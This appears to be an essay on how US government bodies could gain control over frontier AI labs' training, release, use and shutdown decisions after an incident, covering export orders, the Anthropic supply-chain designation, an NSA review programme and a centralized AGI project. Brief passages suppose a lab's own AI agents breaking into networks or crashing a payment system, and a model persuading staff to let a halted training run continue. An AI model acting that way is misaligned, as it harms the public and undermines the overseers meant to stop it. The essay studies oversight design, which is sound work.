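The choice of agency would matter as much as the deadline. In *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024) wanted developers to report dangerous capabilities, before anyone used them, to a new office in the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, with 15 staff and $8 million a year. The bureau administers export controls, so it would be well placed to respond to a report with trade restrictions. Kraprayoon et al. also considered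 CISA, the Energy Department and CAISI's predecessor, which companies might have feared less because it was not a regulator. Threats of hundreds or thousands of deaths would go to the president and the National Security Council, so even this civilian design would put the White House in charge of the worst cases.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) found that the federal framework OpenAI published in June 2026 left the term "critical safety incident" undefined. This matters in practice because four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials had still not settled which ones count. Under OpenAI's plan, labs would write their own safety reports and decide what to black out. CAISI would test models before release but could not block them. The plan would also override state laws at once, including one already in force in California, although the federal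 system might take years to work. Anthropic's framework, published about a week later, would let the government block or reverse the release of models that fail its tests.

In aviation, the NTSB finds the cause of an accident and the Federal Aviation Administration writes the rules, so the body that assigns blame does not gain powers from its own finding. Ortega's single agency would do both jobs, which would probably be faster but would concentrate control. With a separate AI investigator, the first authoritative account would no longer come from the lab, and a president would find it harder to settle on a culprit before the evidence had been gathered. To do this, the investigator would need the legal power to copy a lab's logs on the first day, and members the president could not easily dismiss.

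## How the White House could take control

AI has no such investigator, so a president who wanted to act on the first evening after an incident would have no official findings to wait for. He would need either a law authorizing the order or a company willing to obey without one. Congress has never passed a law on who may stop a frontier model. The powers a president could use come from laws on wartime production, exports, sanctions and government purchasing, and none of them covers all four decisions about a model.

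### Production orders

Under Commerce Department rules, a company normally has 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject a priority order under the Defense Production Act, and much less time in an emergency. Unless the department directs otherwise, the company may refuse if the buyer won't accept its usual terms of sale or if it doesn't supply the item. A lab could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms, and that it has never sold a version of its model without safeguards. The blogger jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, adds that officials could not write a clear specification for a model without safeguards, because even the engineers can't fully predict what a training run will produce.

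The president could use the act's allocation power to control AI training by controlling the supply of chips. To control the general civilian market for a material, he must first find that it is scarce and critical, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. This would be awkward if he only wanted a lab to stop training, because he would be claiming chips for national defence in order to leave them idle. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* notes that people disagree about whether such measures are feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

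Two lesser-known sections of the Defense Production Act might be more useful in the first weeks. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* that section 705 lets the president survey companies about their capabilities, which could include models they use only internally. Section 708 lets him bring rivals together to agree not to release models with certain capabilities, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first consult the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and find that nothing less harmful to competition would work. Participation would be voluntary, but few labs would want to refuse after a disaster.

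### Export controls and Fable 5

Export controls work much faster. For example, at 5:21 pm on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. The letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a bypass method.

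Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, although CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the company could not separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough. The government's power over exports therefore also took the models off the US market.

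Woodward and Rogoyski describe the directive as a Commerce Department requirement to obtain a licence before providing the models to any foreign person. American export law has long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Ten days earlier, Trump's order on covered frontier models (Executive Order 14409) had disclaimed any power to require a licence, but the department found that power in export law.

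The department also decided who regained access to the models. That same month it authorised their release to specific trusted partners, according to a law firm note that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. In the meantime, businesses and governments in allied countries had lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. Officials briefly controlled the release of two frontier models and had partial control over their use.

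The letter covered only Anthropic's models, but other labs had reason to change their behaviour. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the letter an escalation and says that developers need to consider checking their users' nationality. Labs that can check could keep serving Americans after a similar order, so the government would have less control over them than it had over Anthropic. Other labs might consult officials informally before releasing a comparable model.

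After an accident, an export-control order like the June one would not stop American engineers from running a dangerous model inside their own company. It could stop foreign researchers from working on the model, which might slow training a good deal but might also exclude people the lab needed to shut the model down.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 applies when the president declares a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He may then block transactions and freeze property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and he can sign the order the same day.

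The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) would suit a response to an attack by a foreign state or criminal group. The president could cut the attackers' suppliers off from American cloud services, or block foreign customers' dealings with a lab. After a domestic accident, he would need to identify a foreign threat, perhaps the danger of a rival capturing an escaped model. Even then, the act would apply more easily to a lab's foreign customers and investors than to its training runs.

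The act also exempts "information or informational materials" from many of its controls. In 2020 federal judges blocked Trump's attempt to use the act against the video app TikTok, partly because of that exemption. A lab could argue that a model's answers, or even its weights, count as information.

### Purchasing power and the blacklisting of Anthropic

The government is also a customer. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In such a disagreement the government ordinarily buys from another company, which gives it a say over its own use of a model but not over anyone else's.

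Hegseth went further at a meeting on February 24, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on February 27 to provide Claude without the restrictions. Otherwise he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. The first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, and the second that it was essential to it.

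At 3:47 pm on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth then posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's purchasing, suspended Anthropic's models that day. Three days later, officials wrote the four-page memo that justified the designation.

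The formal designation of March 3 rested on two laws. Section 3252 of the military code lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems because of the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts on March 9 because the laws have different routes for review.

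In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 that restored the status quo of February 27. She specified that it did not require the department to use Claude (Lin, 2026). On August 27 she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. She also found that section 3252 gave Hegseth no authority to bar the company from other agencies or to make every defence contractor cut ties with it.

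The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit sided with the government on the second law. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in wartime AI purchases, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September it upheld the designation two to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* says the majority read "manipulate" to cover Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks, regardless of the company's motive. Anthropic had argued that the law was aimed at suppliers acting in bad faith.

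As a result, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in military work. The ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

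Anthropic lost customers because of the designation, but the White House gained almost no control. The company kept its two restrictions and still decided what to train and release. The boycott in Hegseth's post could have had a much larger effect, because most of Anthropic's computing power is in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and at least two of those companies have military contracts. If the boycott had forced them to choose the military over Anthropic, Anthropic could no longer have trained frontier models, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*.

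### What each instrument reaches

Informal pressure is the only tool that could be used on all four decisions, because it isn't limited to powers granted by law, but it works only if the company gives in. Anthropic refused in February, under an explicit threat and a three-day deadline, but the demand concerned principles it had defended in public. A lab whose own agents had just crashed a payment network would be in a much weaker position, and most of its customers would want it to comply. Six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September without such a disaster.

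| Instrument | Time to first effect | Decisions it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act priority orders | Up to three weeks, less in an emergency | Use, by putting the government first |
| Defense Production Act allocation | Probably weeks | Training, through the supply of chips |
| Export controls | Hours | Release and use, and indirectly training and stopping |
| IEEPA | Hours to days | Release and use involving foreigners |
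| Supply-chain designation | Hours to days | Use by the military and its contractors |
| Procurement | Days to months | Use by the government |
| Informal pressure | Hours to days | All four, if the company gives way |

The times for export controls and the supply-chain designation come from the events of 2026, and the others are estimates based on how the laws work. None of the statutes clearly lets the president stop an American company's own staff from training a model. To do that, he would have to combine a doubtful claim on the company's chips with a phone call to its chief executive.

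### The limits, and how soon they apply

The best-known legal limit dates from the Korean War. On April 8, 1952, hours before a planned strike, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills. He cited no statute authorising the seizure and relied on his general powers as president and commander-in-chief. A district judge ruled against him three weeks later, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold. The Supreme Court ended the seizure on June 2, by six votes to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

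Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion became the usual test of presidential power. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its will. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it, which hurt Truman's case.

*Youngstown* makes it hard for a president to seize a lab simply by declaring an emergency. It is much less of an obstacle to an order that invokes a statute, even if the order stretches the statute's meaning, because the dispute is then about how to interpret the statute. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected Anthropic's claim that the government had violated the separation of powers, although the company won on most of its other claims.

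Truman held the steel mills for 55 days. Anthropic waited 27 days for its first injunction, six months for judgment in California and nearly seven for the D.C. ruling. By then the department's 180-day deadline for removing Claude had passed. A judge can act within days in an extreme case, but the D.C. Circuit's refusal in April suggests that courts may hesitate during a war, and they might well do the same after a disaster. Under export law a company would have even fewer grounds to sue, mainly constitutional claims, because Congress exempted most licensing decisions from the statute that courts normally use to review agencies.

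The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, but the owners usually have to sue for the money afterwards. The government took over coal mines in 1943 to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court did not settle one owner's claim until 1951. Compensation for a frontier lab would be enormous, and a cautious Treasury might object to the cost. In early March traders expected Anthropic to be worth about $550 billion when it listed its shares. But a president who uses a licence or a purchasing ban takes no property in the ordinary sense, so the government may never have to pay.

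Lab staff could resist sooner. According to jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, a handful of researchers can make the difference between a leading lab and an average one, many of them are already rich, and California lets them move to a competitor at will. In his imagined scenario, the government forces a lab to retrain its model, a few senior people leave within a month, work slows, investors get scared, and officials end up in charge of a lab that has fallen behind. OpenAI and Google staff have shown some willingness to resist. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports that 100 OpenAI employees and 856 Google employees signed a letter urging their bosses to refuse the uses that Anthropic had refused.

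The threat of resignations matters only if the president wants the lab to keep building. If he wants it to stop, as he may after a misalignment accident, losing its best people would help him.

The industry's economic weight is the fastest check on the White House. Astral Codex Ten reports that after Hegseth announced the designation, traders' estimate of Anthropic's future value fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then recovered within a day or two. One explanation was that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which together had perhaps $100 billion at stake in the company, would persuade officials to apply the designation narrowly. Traders gave the designation a 28% chance of surviving in court, which now looks too low because one of its two legal bases has so far survived.

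The government's own need for the models may limit the White House just as much. By April 17, seven weeks after Trump's ban, White House officials were discussing cooperation on Mythos with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The NSA and NASA had begun to deploy it, according to news reports cited in the California ruling. The government would find it hard to boycott a model that is good at finding security flaws, particularly after a cyberattack.

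In the first week, a president would face resistance mainly from investors, officials who depend on the models, and the company itself. Courts might start to matter in the first month. If the company obeys at once, as Anthropic did in June, there may be no lawsuit to test the order.

### Incidents that favour the White House

The president's main advantage over Congress is speed, so fast-moving incidents favour him. If AI agents were breaking into one bank after another, an export order could force the developer to withdraw their model from public use that evening if it had no way to tell foreign users from domestic ones.

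The president also gains when no agency is responsible, as after a misalignment accident. At first, such an accident might therefore help the White House more than an attack would, even if it strengthens regulators in the longer run.

The number of companies involved matters just as much. The June directive worked because one firm ran both models on computers it controlled, and a letter like that could not have recalled an open-weight model. Slow harms, such as a gradual rise in AI-assisted fraud, give the president little reason to act before a hearing.

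In the accident version of the payments outage, all three conditions would hold. The president could take the lab's public models off the market within hours. But the agents that caused the damage would be running inside the lab, where American engineers could legally continue their tests, so he would have to ask the lab to stop. It would almost certainly agree.

### Whether a president would give the powers back

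Some evidence suggests that a president would use these powers reluctantly and then drop them. The Trump administration came to office opposed to AI regulation. In January 2025 Trump revoked President Joe Biden's order, which used the Defense Production Act to make labs report large training runs and safety test results, so a president has given up such a power before. Officials opened Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to trusted partners within weeks, and they were negotiating with Anthropic again within days of the blacklisting. On March 4, the day Anthropic received formal notice of its designation, a senior Pentagon official emailed Amodei, "we are very close here". On this view, officials use such powers as threats and lose interest once they get what they want or find that they need the product.

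Those who disagree point out that such orders are hard to end. Presidents can renew a national emergency every year, and they have kept the one declared over Iran in 1979 in force for more than 45 years. Congress can end an emergency by resolution, but the president can veto the resolution, so in practice opponents need two-thirds of both chambers. The designation of Anthropic has no end date. The government was still defending it in court nearly nine months later, though it no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere with Claude once the military had deployed it, a fear central to the original risk assessment.

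Individual orders tend to loosen when the government needs the company, and the concessions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 fit that pattern. But the legal authority behind them lasts much longer than any one order. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* observes that the ruling may turn a law associated with hostile or compromised suppliers into one the government can use against domestic companies whose restrictions it dislikes. Unless the full court or Congress changes that, the next president will inherit the power, along with an export-control precedent under which a single letter took two frontier models off the market in an evening.

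## How control could pass to the military or the intelligence agencies

An intelligence agency would probably gain control more slowly than the White House could, through reviews of new models that companies accept one at a time. An incident would speed up the process. *Locked Down*, an essay published in early August 2026 by Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, gives the most detailed forecast of this kind. He expects officials to react reluctantly to one scare after another, overreaching and partly retreating each time but keeping some of the new control.

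### Leicht's forecast

| Step | What happens | Status when Leicht wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Informal consultation | Officials with no legal power over releases ask for a say, and the labs agree | Already happening |
| Early access | The NSA sees new models before other outsiders do | Ordered in June, with the detailed rules just finished |
| Classified criteria | Only insiders know which models qualify and why | Ordered in June |
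| Slow approvals | Officials draw out their tests, and the labs wait | Prediction |
| Full lockdown | The government turns a lab into something close to a public body | Prediction, with few details |

Leicht bases the first step on three cases. Officials stopped Anthropic from widening Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected organisations access to Mythos. They told OpenAI to hold back its GPT-5.6 models. They also imposed export controls on Fable 5 after feeling excluded from the decision to release it. Leicht concludes that no sensible developer will again release a frontier model without asking officials first.

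But in all three cases the companies later got much of what they wanted. On June 2 Anthropic announced that it would expand access to Mythos from roughly 50 organisations to 200, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July, and the administration eased the restrictions on Anthropic's models. The cases show that officials could delay a release without a statute, but not that they could block one permanently.

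### What Executive Order 14409 does

Trump's June order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up the review of frontier models. Its main provisions, as the White House published them, divide the decisions like this:

| Provision | Who decides | Voluntary for developers? | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of hacking ability, and the threshold for concern | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA | No, the government sets them alone | Classified |
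| Whether a model is a "covered frontier model" | The NSA's director, after consulting other officials | Developers choose whether to submit unreleased models | No duty to publish |
| Government access for up to 30 days | The developer | Yes | No duty to publish |
| Which "trusted partners" get the model early | The developer and the government together | Yes | No stated criteria |

The 30 days come before trusted partners, such as power companies, get the model, so a developer that tests with partners for two months would show the government its model up to three months before the public sees it. The designation covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a model that could help design a biological virus but was poor at breaking into computers.

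Designation creates no legal duty, but Breaking Defense (2026) points out that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight, because the agency will maintain its tests whether or not they take part. The order also creates no enforceable rights, so developers cannot use it to challenge a designation in court.

How much the order changes is disputed. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls it largely an extension of existing industry practice to more agencies, since labs already gave some officials early access. This is right about the access, but the order also gives an intelligence agency the new role of deciding which models need attention.

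### How a delay could become a veto

The order gives the NSA no power to extend the 30 days, so a lab could legally release its model on day 31. Whether it would do so depends on what it fears would happen if it ignored a request to wait. For example, if ignoring the request carried a one-in-four chance of an export directive that took the model off the market for four weeks, the expected loss would be one week of sales (0.25 × 4). The lab would then accept a delay of a few days but probably not one of two months.

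After a major cyberattack, the lab might think a six-month directive was almost certain, and it would then wait nearly as long as officials asked. So slow approvals are more likely to work as a veto after an incident, without the NSA needing any new powers.

Waiting also sets some labs back more than others. If open-weight models are about four months behind, as Mozilla estimates, a month's review uses up about a quarter of the closed labs' lead. If every closed lab waits equally long, they keep their positions relative to one another but all lose ground to open developers.

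### The unpublished framework

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agencies finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline, but that the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. On August 4 officials briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few others, and told them that the document would stay private. The order requires secrecy for the tests but not for the framework, so withholding the framework was a separate choice. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

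Most public information about the framework comes from anonymous sources. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term, and it excludes open-weight models. During the review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who uses it and limit their own employees' access. Limiting employees' access would give the government some influence over how a lab uses its own model, which outsiders can otherwise barely influence.

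It is also unclear what the companies accepted. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but the White House announced no agreements afterwards, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the scheme a "de facto licensing regime". Secrecy might weaken the scheme, because companies that were not at the briefing may be reluctant to join a review whose rules they have not seen, people familiar with the meeting told Semafor (*White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*).

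### The NSA and CAISI

The Commerce Department's CAISI was the government's main tester of frontier models until June. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards so that testers could see what the models could do. Its agreements also allowed testing in classified settings, so classified testing did not in itself require the NSA.

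The order reduced Commerce's role to being consulted. At about the same time, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reports. One of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Some officials thought the order gave work that CAISI already did to a new group. Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, about the halt and publicly called for publication to resume.

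CAISI was renamed CAISSI in autumn. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its remit is to lead unclassified evaluations of commercial models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It is also industry's main contact in the government for testing. The NSA runs the classified tests of hacking ability and decides which models count as covered. Both bodies therefore test cyber risks, and the main difference is whether the work is secret. If officials classify more of the results, work will move from CAISSI to the NSA without a change to either body's remit.

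### Why the arrangement would last

The government has a good reason to classify the tests, because publishing them would show foreign hackers which methods of attack it can recognise. But publication would also let outsiders check whether the NSA had set a sensible threshold and applied it equally to every lab. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) notes that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Freedom-of-information requests would not produce the tests or the results either.

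Over time, this would make it harder to give the work to anyone else. After a year of secret reviews, the NSA would have detailed results on every submitted model, and only its staff would have experience interpreting them. When Congress or the president assigned the next task, the agency could truthfully say that nobody else was as well prepared. Researchers would need a security clearance to work on the most dangerous models, so more of the expertise would move into the government. Leicht calls this effect self-reinforcing. Critics who suspected that the NSA was too strict, or had been talked out of a warning, would have no evidence to show a committee.

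The mechanism depends on outsiders being unable to do comparable work. Anyone can test a model after its release, and independent evaluators such as METR already have strong technical staff. If these evaluators published good evaluations, the NSA would find it harder to claim unique expertise, at least about released models.

### Incidents that favour the agencies

A cyberattack would favour the NSA most. It has some of the government's strongest cyber specialists, and the order already covers models that are good at hacking. CISA, the civilian alternative, has lost about a third of its staff and is on its third acting director, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in government. An accident in which a lab's own agents broke into other networks might also bring in the NSA, though after the July break-in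 it was METR and Redwood Research that examined OpenAI's failure.

If a foreign state stole a model's weights, the agencies would have an even clearer claim to a role inside the labs, and would be more likely to gain one. Trump's memorandum of June 5, NSPM-11, already directs the secretaries of defence and energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to help industry secure data centres and advanced AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Horizon says the NSA's part could include joint attack exercises and help with vetting staff. Companies take part by choice, but after a theft officials might make accepting this help a condition of government contracts. An agency that vets staff could influence who trains a model, which it could not do by reviewing the model before release.

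Biological threats make a weaker case for NSA control, because the agency has no special expertise in disease. They do give officials a strong reason for secrecy, since a published test might teach someone how to make a weapon. But the Energy Department's weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia already have classified facilities and specialists in biological and chemical weapons, and CAISI's remit covers both. A biological incident would probably create a second centre of classified testing in a civilian department, and perhaps a larger role for health agencies. The NSA would gain little unless the attackers had stolen the model or were working for a foreign state.

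### Objections

The most common objection is that the agencies have too few AI researchers. This shortage would probably keep them from training a frontier model themselves, but it is much less likely to keep them from controlling releases. The NSA has the skilled hackers needed to see that a model can break into a power company, and asking a lab to wait another week takes even fewer people. The shortage makes mistakes more likely, because officials who understand a model poorly may delay a harmless one or miss a danger that does not look like hacking.

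CAISI's survival is a better objection. Leicht himself describes its return from near closure as evidence that a competent civilian body can win back a role. In October, CAISI helped Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests, launch DualChem, 600 questions on chemistry that has both good and harmful uses (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*).

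The centre's independence is doubtful, though. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials. The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing research, although its website still listed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June. A centre that answers to the White House could limit the NSA's role, but this would give the president more control rather than spread it more widely.

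Rivalry inside the government is a third obstacle. In June, a Commerce Department export directive temporarily cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The Treasury leads the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order created, although it had little to do with AI policy before 2026. Sources told Axios that officials from several agencies, not the NSA alone, would carry out the framework's reviews. This division of authority makes it less likely that the NSA would gain lasting sole control in the absence of a crisis. After an attack, a president may well put one agency in charge, and the agency that already runs the classified tests would have an advantage.

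The companies also have influence. An earlier draft of the order gave the government 90 days with a model, and opponents in the administration got that down to 30. Leicht considers this a marginal concession because the review survived, but 60 days matter to a lab whose rivals are a few months behind. OpenAI publicly argued for keeping evaluations at CAISI. However, good relations with officials may make companies less inclined to resist. Leicht expects Anthropic, whose leaders take security threats seriously, to oppose the agencies less than other powerful companies would, and he thinks labs that fear their own models may welcome sharing the responsibility. An incident would make those labs more willing to share it.

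### Military control and intelligence control

Forecasts usually combine military and intelligence control, as the IAPS workshop did in its 46% estimate. The NSA makes them hard to separate because it is an intelligence agency inside the Department of War, and its director, General Joshua Rudd, also leads US Cyber Command, which runs military operations online.

Military commanders want to use capable models quickly and without the developer's restrictions. Contracts would mainly give them control over how they use models, and perhaps over training if they paid for a model built to their specifications. Congress can follow much of this through the defence budget. An intelligence agency gains more from seeing a model first and deciding who else may see it, so it would mainly seek influence over release, under rules that few outsiders could examine.

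The NSA may also have its own reason to want a model's public release delayed. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reports that the agency is experimenting with Mythos to test American military networks and look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. If a similar model became public, defenders in those countries could use it to find and repair the same flaws. There is no public evidence that this has influenced a review, but classification would make such evidence hard to obtain.

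Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models". Access is much less than control, since it can mean just using a company's online service. Kosiba did not say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model, and his remarks did not show that the review programme was fully working.

The dispute with Anthropic shows how far the military and the intelligence agencies can diverge. While the Department of War was defending its blacklisting of the company in court, the NSA had obtained exceptions to it. A war would probably strengthen the commanders who want unrestricted models, even if that meant faster releases to the armed forces. A theft of weights would strengthen the officials who want to restrict access, perhaps even for some of the military's own contractors.

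## How one lab could be designated

A theft of weights or a war would give the military and the NSA a reason to deal with fewer companies, because it is simpler to guard one lab's weights, vet its staff and manage its contract than to do the same for five. Purchasing, security rules, chip supply and investment could each leave one private company in the lead with state backing, without the government seizing anything or announcing a winner.

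### Four routes to a single lab

The most direct way to designate one lab is to exclude the others from government work. Four frontier developers each received a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). Anthropic, which had been blacklisted, was not among the eight companies that signed new agreements in May 2026. Excluding it did not leave a single supplier, because those eight companies shared the work. To leave only one, officials would need grounds to exclude all the others, and they have spent nearly nine months in court defending one exclusion.

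Security rules could reduce the number of eligible labs with less effort. In September Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make the Pentagon's large AI suppliers report how they vet staff and protect model weights. Suppliers would have to recertify their reports every 90 days and notify the Pentagon of an acute national security risk within 72 hours. The bill sets no minimum security standard, but Congress could add one after a theft of model weights.

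In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) noted that no company then met the third of RAND's five security levels, which would probably stop criminal gangs and insiders. If Congress required level four for sensitive work, perhaps no lab would qualify at first, and the first that did would be the only one doing that work until another qualified. Belfield expected labs to need help from intelligence agencies to reach the highest levels. The agencies could therefore influence which lab got the work by choosing which to help first.

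The government could also direct computing power to one project. Belfield estimated that a frontier training run in 2030 might need tens of millions of advanced chips and 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people uses. If the country could support only a few such runs, the officials who allocated the chips would decide which labs could train frontier models. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the White House plans to do this under the Defense Production Act. Allocation would hurt rivals more than the other routes would, because the chosen lab would receive computing power taken from them, but its legal basis is doubtful.

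Finally, the government could take shares in one lab, which would change the government's incentives even if the shares carried no vote. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, a 5% stake is worth about $43 billion. If an order to withdraw a model cut the company's value by a fifth, the government would lose about $8.5 billion on paper, but it would gain if the same order to a rival sent customers to OpenAI. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders suspect that companies willing to give up stock expect to get back more in favourable policies.

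### How far the stakes had gone

The Trump administration had already made three deals of this kind in other industries. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* gives their terms:

| Company | What the government got | Power that came with it |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | Nearly 10% of the shares for $8.9 billion | The right to buy 5% more if Intel loses majority control of its chip manufacturing |
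| MP Materials, a rare-earth miner | An effective 15% stake for $400 million | The position of largest shareholder, and a ten-year right to buy more at a set price |
| U.S. Steel | A golden share, with no equity | A veto over plant closures and other major decisions |

The U.S. Steel terms would matter most for control of frontier AI. A golden share in one lab, with a veto over releases, would make that lab the government's partner at almost no cost.

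Talks about the US government taking a stake in OpenAI became public in June 2026. According to *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026), Altman first raised the idea with Trump in 2025, and the discussions centred on companies giving up equity voluntarily. Trump called a government stake in the AI giants "a beautiful thing". Traders' odds that the government would own part of OpenAI by the end of the year rose from 18% to 64% in three days, according to *OpenAI Government Stake Hits 64% After Trump-Sanders-Altman Convergence* (Prediction Hunt, 2026). David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, opposed the idea and warned against nationalization (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

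In July the Financial Times reported that Altman wanted every leading American lab to give 5% of its shares to a public fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend from oil wealth. This would make designation less likely, because a government with the same share in every lab would have no financial reason to prefer one of them. It might, however, want to protect them all from open-weight competitors. The plan would favour a single company only if OpenAI gave its shares and the others refused.

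According to SAN, none of the others had said whether they would take part, and the fund would probably need an act of Congress. In October Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to its own benefit fund, subject to stockholders' approval (Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*).

### Inside a centralized project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* gives the most detailed account of how the government might go further and run a single project itself. It assumes that the government has already centralised AGI development, without arguing for or against that decision. A civilian-led board of technical experts would head the project, and Congress would give it binding authority over the main decisions.

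Technical teams would have to present a safety case to the board at set checkpoints, giving a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. The checkpoints would come before and after the main stage of training, before staff used the model in their own research, and before the model gained access to new systems or data. Work could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. Because nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, the project should expect to pause.

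Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could halt a training run through one contact person. The project would keep that person away from the model so that it could not persuade them to let the run continue. Longer pauses would need more senior approval, and the board would make the final decision to resume training or extend the pause. The president could also order an immediate halt, but only through the same contact, because the data centres would have no outside connection. Urgent warnings would travel on a channel modelled on CRITIC, an American system for critical intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average time for such messages to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

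Under this design, the company whose engineers did the work would control almost none of the four decisions. The board would control training and internal use, and would share the power to stop with the staff and the president. But after a disaster, a president could start a project much faster than Congress could create the board. Without the board, a project using the same data centres and engineers would amount to an executive takeover.

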